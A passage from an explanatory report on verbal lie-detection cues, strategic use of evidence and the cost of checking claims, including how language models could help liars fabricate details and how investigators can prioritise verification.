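| Verifiable details, truth-tellers | 17.9 | 7.2 |
| Verifiable details, liars | 7.0 | 3.8 |
| Cohen's d, verifiable details | 1.14 | 0.50 |
| Cohen's d, all details | 1.56 | 0.80 |

The difference in verifiable details remained in the replication but was less than half as large, perhaps partly because the replication covered a shorter period (15 minutes instead of 30). In both experiments, total detail separated honest people from liars better than verifiable detail did, so Verschuere and colleagues question whether sorting the details is worth the effort. They warned everybody, so their replication can't show whether the warning widened the gap.

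The number of verifiable details also varied greatly among honest people. The standard deviation, 8.4, was larger than the average, and one person gave 43. Many probably gave very few. Someone who spent the afternoon reading alone at home may have none, so a low count is weak evidence of lying.

### A count is not a check

Coders using the Verifiability Approach count the details that could be checked, without checking them. They count coffee with Ana as verifiable even if Ana does not exist. The count is useful only if liars hold such details back, and they have little reason to do so unless they expect somebody to check. In the replication, only 33 of the 72 participants thought a check was likely, despite the warning. Among those 33, the d for verifiable details was 0.64 instead of 0.50. This is consistent with fear of checking having an effect, but the group was too small to show that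 it does (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 1.38).

A language model can invent a named witness as easily as a green awning. In the 2025 rewriting study, the model added details that nobody could check, so it is unclear how the number of verifiable details would change if liars asked the model for false witnesses and payments instead. The number would probably rise, at least for liars who did not expect anyone to check.

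Invented names can also appear alongside real ones. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had seven language models write false or misleading news articles on 60 topics. In the wholly invented articles, most of the real names were of institutions, such as the Federal Reserve, and most of the invented names were of individuals, such as experts and contacts. A reader who confirmed that the Federal Reserve exists would still have no evidence that an expert named in the same article does.

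The protection therefore comes from checking, or from the liar's belief that someone will check. An organisation that announces checks but never makes them will lose this protection once liars find out. Fear of checking also doesn't stop honest people from unknowingly passing on details that a model invented.

### Complications and plausibility

Other cues might be harder to fake than the total amount of detail. One is the number of complications in a story, such as a friend waiting at the wrong entrance. Inventing complications takes imagination, and liars tend to keep their stories simple, partly because they think complications sound suspicious.

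Liars may keep their accounts simple even when they have nothing to invent. *Verbal Lie Detection*, the 2022 review, describes an experiment in which people lied only about why they had carried out a mission. The interviewer asked only what they had done, which they could describe truthfully, yet they gave fewer details than honest people. This suggests that saying less is partly a choice, which a liar could reverse after learning that the judge looks for detail.

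In their 2021 meta-analysis, Vrij and colleagues found that honest people mentioned more complications than liars, with a d of 0.51 to 0.62. That corresponds to an accuracy of about 60% to 62%, slightly higher than for total detail. But all the studies came from the group that had developed the cue. In the Dutch interviews described earlier, complications hardly differed between truths and lies.

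The same meta-analysis found that liars more often gave the general, common-knowledge details mentioned earlier. They also more often used what Vrij and colleagues call self-handicapping strategies, which are reasons for not saying more, such as that a bungee jump lasted only a few moments. The differences were 0.37 to 0.50 standard deviations. A judge who hears these signs and no complications has somewhat better grounds for suspicion than one who only notices a lack of detail.

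In *The Efficacy of Using Countermeasures in a Model Statement Interview*, Vrij, Leal and colleagues (2020) tested whether coached liars could fake complications. They interviewed 201 students in Lebanon, Mexico and South Korea about a trip to a city; 104 of the students had invented the trip. Everyone had up to 20 minutes to prepare and could use the internet. About half read an explanation of how complications, common-knowledge details and self-handicapping strategies relate to lying. Liars who had read it still mentioned fewer complications than honest people.

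This may not hold against a determined liar. Students who received the explanation rated themselves only 4.6 out of 7 for how thoroughly they had read it and 4.1 for how well they had understood it. Afterwards, a third of them did not know that honest people mention more complications. Total detail also still distinguished honest people from liars, so the experiment does not show that complications are harder to fake than detail.

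As in the earlier coaching experiments, the most realistic comparison is between informed liars and uninformed honest people. Vrij and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between these groups over the whole interview. The groups differed only in what they added after hearing a model statement, a recorded example of a detailed account.

A language model would probably have less trouble with the explanation than the students did, and it can write complications on request. The invented story of the lamp already has at least two: the display model had no box, and Ana was at the wrong door.

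Judges may also find complications difficult to recognise. Deeb and colleagues gave 38 people a short training session with examples and a practice test, while another 49 received no training. Each person then judged ten transcripts. The trained judges found only 29% of the complications, and most of the passages they marked were not complications. Neither group could tell truths from lies, and the AUC was 0.50.

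Plausibility, or how likely it is that events happened as the speaker describes, is easier to judge during an interview. Vrij and colleagues report that it separates honest people from liars better than most verbal cues. It also overlaps with the other cues. In a reanalysis of five datasets, the number of complications and the number of checkable sources, such as named people, together accounted for almost 40% of the variation in plausibility ratings.

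Vrij and colleagues knew of no research on whether coached liars can fake plausibility. They doubted that liars could, because nobody can give them concrete instructions for sounding plausible. A language model doesn't need such instructions, since it learned to write by predicting what is likely to come next. Human experts have found most of one model's fabricated evidence credible. An implausible account may deserve more questions, but checking plausibility is probably a poor way to detect false accounts written by a model.

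The experiments on verifiable details, complications and plausibility all used accounts that people had produced themselves. Unlike total detail, these three cues still need to be tested against lies rewritten by a language model.

### Comparing the account with hidden evidence

An investigator who already has some evidence can use it without revealing it at first. In the Strategic Use of Evidence technique, the interviewer asks for a free account, then asks questions that give the speaker a chance to explain the evidence, and then discloses it. If the evidence places the speaker somewhere, honest people usually mention having been there. Liars tend to avoid the subject or deny it, and a denial contradicts the evidence.

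In *Using large language model based AI suspects*, Li, Granhag and colleagues (2026) explain how to disclose a single piece of evidence gradually. In their example, someone has killed a man in his villa after his birthday party, and the police have found a suspect's fingerprints on a wine glass there. The interviewer might first say only that the police have information placing the suspect in the city, then become more specific until finally mentioning the fingerprints. A liar who keeps denying having been at the villa contradicts the evidence, while one who changes the story to fit the evidence contradicts their own earlier statement.

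Coaching only partly helps liars against this method. According to Vrij and colleagues, liars in a 2016 experiment who knew about the technique admitted more of what they had done than other liars, but still less than honest people did. Vrij and colleagues argue that making a story agree with the evidence is harder than adding the kinds of detail that honest people give. It should be especially hard when the liar does not know what the evidence is. A language model does not have that information either. It could help a liar prepare an innocent reason for having been at the villa, but the liar would then have to admit having been there.

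Li and colleagues tested whether people could learn the technique by practising on suspects played by a language model. In the main test, 78 interviewers questioned 78 human mock suspects. One group of interviewers had received instructions, a second had also practised on the AI suspects, and a control group had done neither. Trained interviewers more often disclosed evidence gradually, and they drew more contradictions from liars. The group that had practised judged honesty more accurately than the control group, but its advantage over the instructions-only group was not robust.

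The AI suspects followed simplified rules, and the lying one denied things or left them out until the interviewer presented strong evidence. This was therefore not a test of how well the technique works against a language model that is free to lie.

The technique is also useful outside police work. An insurer with a dated photograph of a damaged car could ask the claimant when the damage happened before mentioning the photograph. A contradiction doesn't prove that someone is lying, because the evidence may be wrong and honest people misremember dates and places.

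### How much one check is worth

A judge who starts with no evidence can pick a detail from the account and look for evidence to check it. Suppose, for illustration, that a check confirms 90% of true details and 20% of invented ones. Checks can go wrong because a witness has forgotten a true detail or a friend is willing to lie to support an invented one.

The likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.20, or 4.5, for a confirmation and 0.10/0.80, or 0.125, for a failure. If the checks are independent, the judge multiplies their ratios.

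| Result of checking | Likelihood ratio | Chance of truth, starting from even odds | Chance of truth, if one account in ten is a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detail confirmed | 4.5 | 82% | 98% |
| Two details confirmed | 20.25 | 95% | 99.5% |
| One confirmed, one failed | 0.56 | 36% | 84% |
| One detail failed | 0.125 | 11% | 53% |

On these assumptions, one confirmed detail is stronger evidence of honesty than a high detail score, which had a likelihood ratio of 2.7 in the most successful of the Dutch studies. But when lies are rare, a speaker is still slightly more likely to be honest than not after one detail fails a check, so the judge should check something else before accusing anyone.

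A check fails when its result goes against the speaker, for instance when the shop has no record of the sale. If the shop has deleted all its records for that day, the check would find nothing whether the speaker was honest or lying. That result has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the judge should not hold it against the speaker.

Confirming a detail remains just as useful when more liars use language models, because a model cannot make a bank record a payment that never happened. A model can help fake a receipt, though, so the judge should get the confirmation from the bank or the shop rather than from the speaker.

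The 95% for two confirmations also requires the checks to be independent. If Ana is covering for the speaker, she will confirm both the mix-up at the station and the coffee. If she would always confirm both details or neither, the second confirmation adds nothing, and the chance that the account is true stays at 82%.

### Details the lie depends on

These calculations assume that if the speaker is lying, the detail under examination is invented. Often it will not be, because many lies sit inside true stories. Suppose that a third of the checkable details in a lying account are invented and the rest are true. If the judge picks one at random, the chance of a confirmation is:

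P(confirmed | lie) = ⅔ × 0.90 + ⅓ × 0.20 = 0.67

The likelihood ratio of a confirmation is then 0.90/0.67, or 1.35, which raises a 50% probability that the speaker is truthful to only 57%. The judge would need about five such confirmations to learn as much as from one confirmation of a detail that has to be false if the speaker is lying.

It therefore helps to ask whether a detail would still be true if the speaker were lying about the main point. Suppose the police suspect the lamp buyer of a burglary across town at four o'clock. The works on the bridge, the rain and the green awning are the same whether or not the speaker was in town. Confirming them would show that the speaker knows the area or has looked at a map and a weather report. The time of the lamp purchase and Ana's movements are much more useful to check, because they bear on where the speaker was at four.

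Text written by language models can have the same problem. Huang and colleagues also had models turn true news articles into misleading ones, and used an AI agent with web search to check the claims. The agent found support for about 96% of the claims in the originals. In the misleading versions, the share ranged from 25% to 83%, depending on how the researchers prompted the models.

At the 83% end of that range, a random claim is only about 1.2 times as likely to be confirmed if it comes from an original article as if it comes from a misleading one (96% against 83%). Failing to find support is more informative, because it happens for about 17% of claims in the misleading articles and 4% in the originals. Starting from even odds, one confirmation would raise the chance that an article is an original to 54%, and one failure would lower it to about 18%. So someone who checks a few claims in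 a long report and finds them correct has learned little about the others.

### What checking costs

A language model can invent the meeting with Ana in a second. To check it, an investigator has to reach Ana and compare her account with the speaker's. Getting camera footage from the shop could take hours or days.

Huang and colleagues compared the cost of writing false or misleading news articles with the cost of checking them. An article cost an average of 1.45 US cents to write and 17.86 cents for an AI agent to check, about 12 times as much. The ratio ranged from 3.6 for the most expensive model to 169 for the cheapest, which wrote articles for 0.13 cents each. Nearly two-thirds of the checking cost went on web searches, with four or five per article at 2.5 cents each.

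These figures leave out the most expensive checking. The agent could search only public information, so it could not settle claims that required an expert or private records. A person would also cost far more than the agent. At $30 an hour, two hours spent checking an article would cost about 4,000 times as much as writing it.

But at 18 cents per article, an organisation could have an agent check 1,000 articles for about $180, so it can afford routine checks of public claims, such as the court cases cited in a legal filing. A person should still open the sources the agent relies on, because language models can also invent the results of a check. Private accounts are harder to check, since a web search won't reveal whether Ana was at the station.

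### What to check first

Professional fact-checkers also face more claims than they have time to check. For *The truth game*, Cazzamatta (2025) interviewed 40 of them and analysed 3,154 of their articles from eight countries. The fact-checkers generally took on a claim only if it was checkable in principle, they had the data and resources to check it, and it had spread widely. Huang and colleagues also consider how much harm a claim could do if people believed it. They warn that models can easily produce articles that look important but are difficult to resolve, and that these may take up time checkers need for other work.

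A judge checking a single account can start by setting aside details that would be true whether or not the account was invented. Among the rest, the best to check first are those most likely to prove false if it was invented, and then those that take the least effort. The exception is evidence that may soon disappear, which the judge should ask for immediately.

For the suspected burglar who claims to have been in town at four o'clock, the order might be:

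| What to do | What to expect if the alibi is false | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the shop to keep its camera footage | The footage will not show the speaker | At once, before the shop deletes it |
| Get the time of the lamp purchase from the bank | There may be no payment, though somebody else could have used the card | First check |
| Ask Ana what she did that afternoon | She may contradict the speaker, or lie to protect a friend | Second check |
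| View the footage | The speaker is missing | If the first two checks leave doubt |
| Look up the bridge works, the weather and the awning | They match the account anyway | Leave out |

The easiest checks can be an inefficient use of time. Looking up the awning might take only ten minutes, but if a truthful person would pass that check 90% of the time and a liar 80%, a confirmation has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1 (0.90/0.80). Matching a single confirmation with a ratio of 4.5 would take about 13 independent checks of that quality, or over two hours.

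It is better to ask Ana "What did you do that afternoon?" than "Did you meet your friend at the station at four?", which tells her what to confirm. The investigator should also try to reach her before the speaker can brief her, because her confirmation is much weaker evidence once they have agreed on a story.
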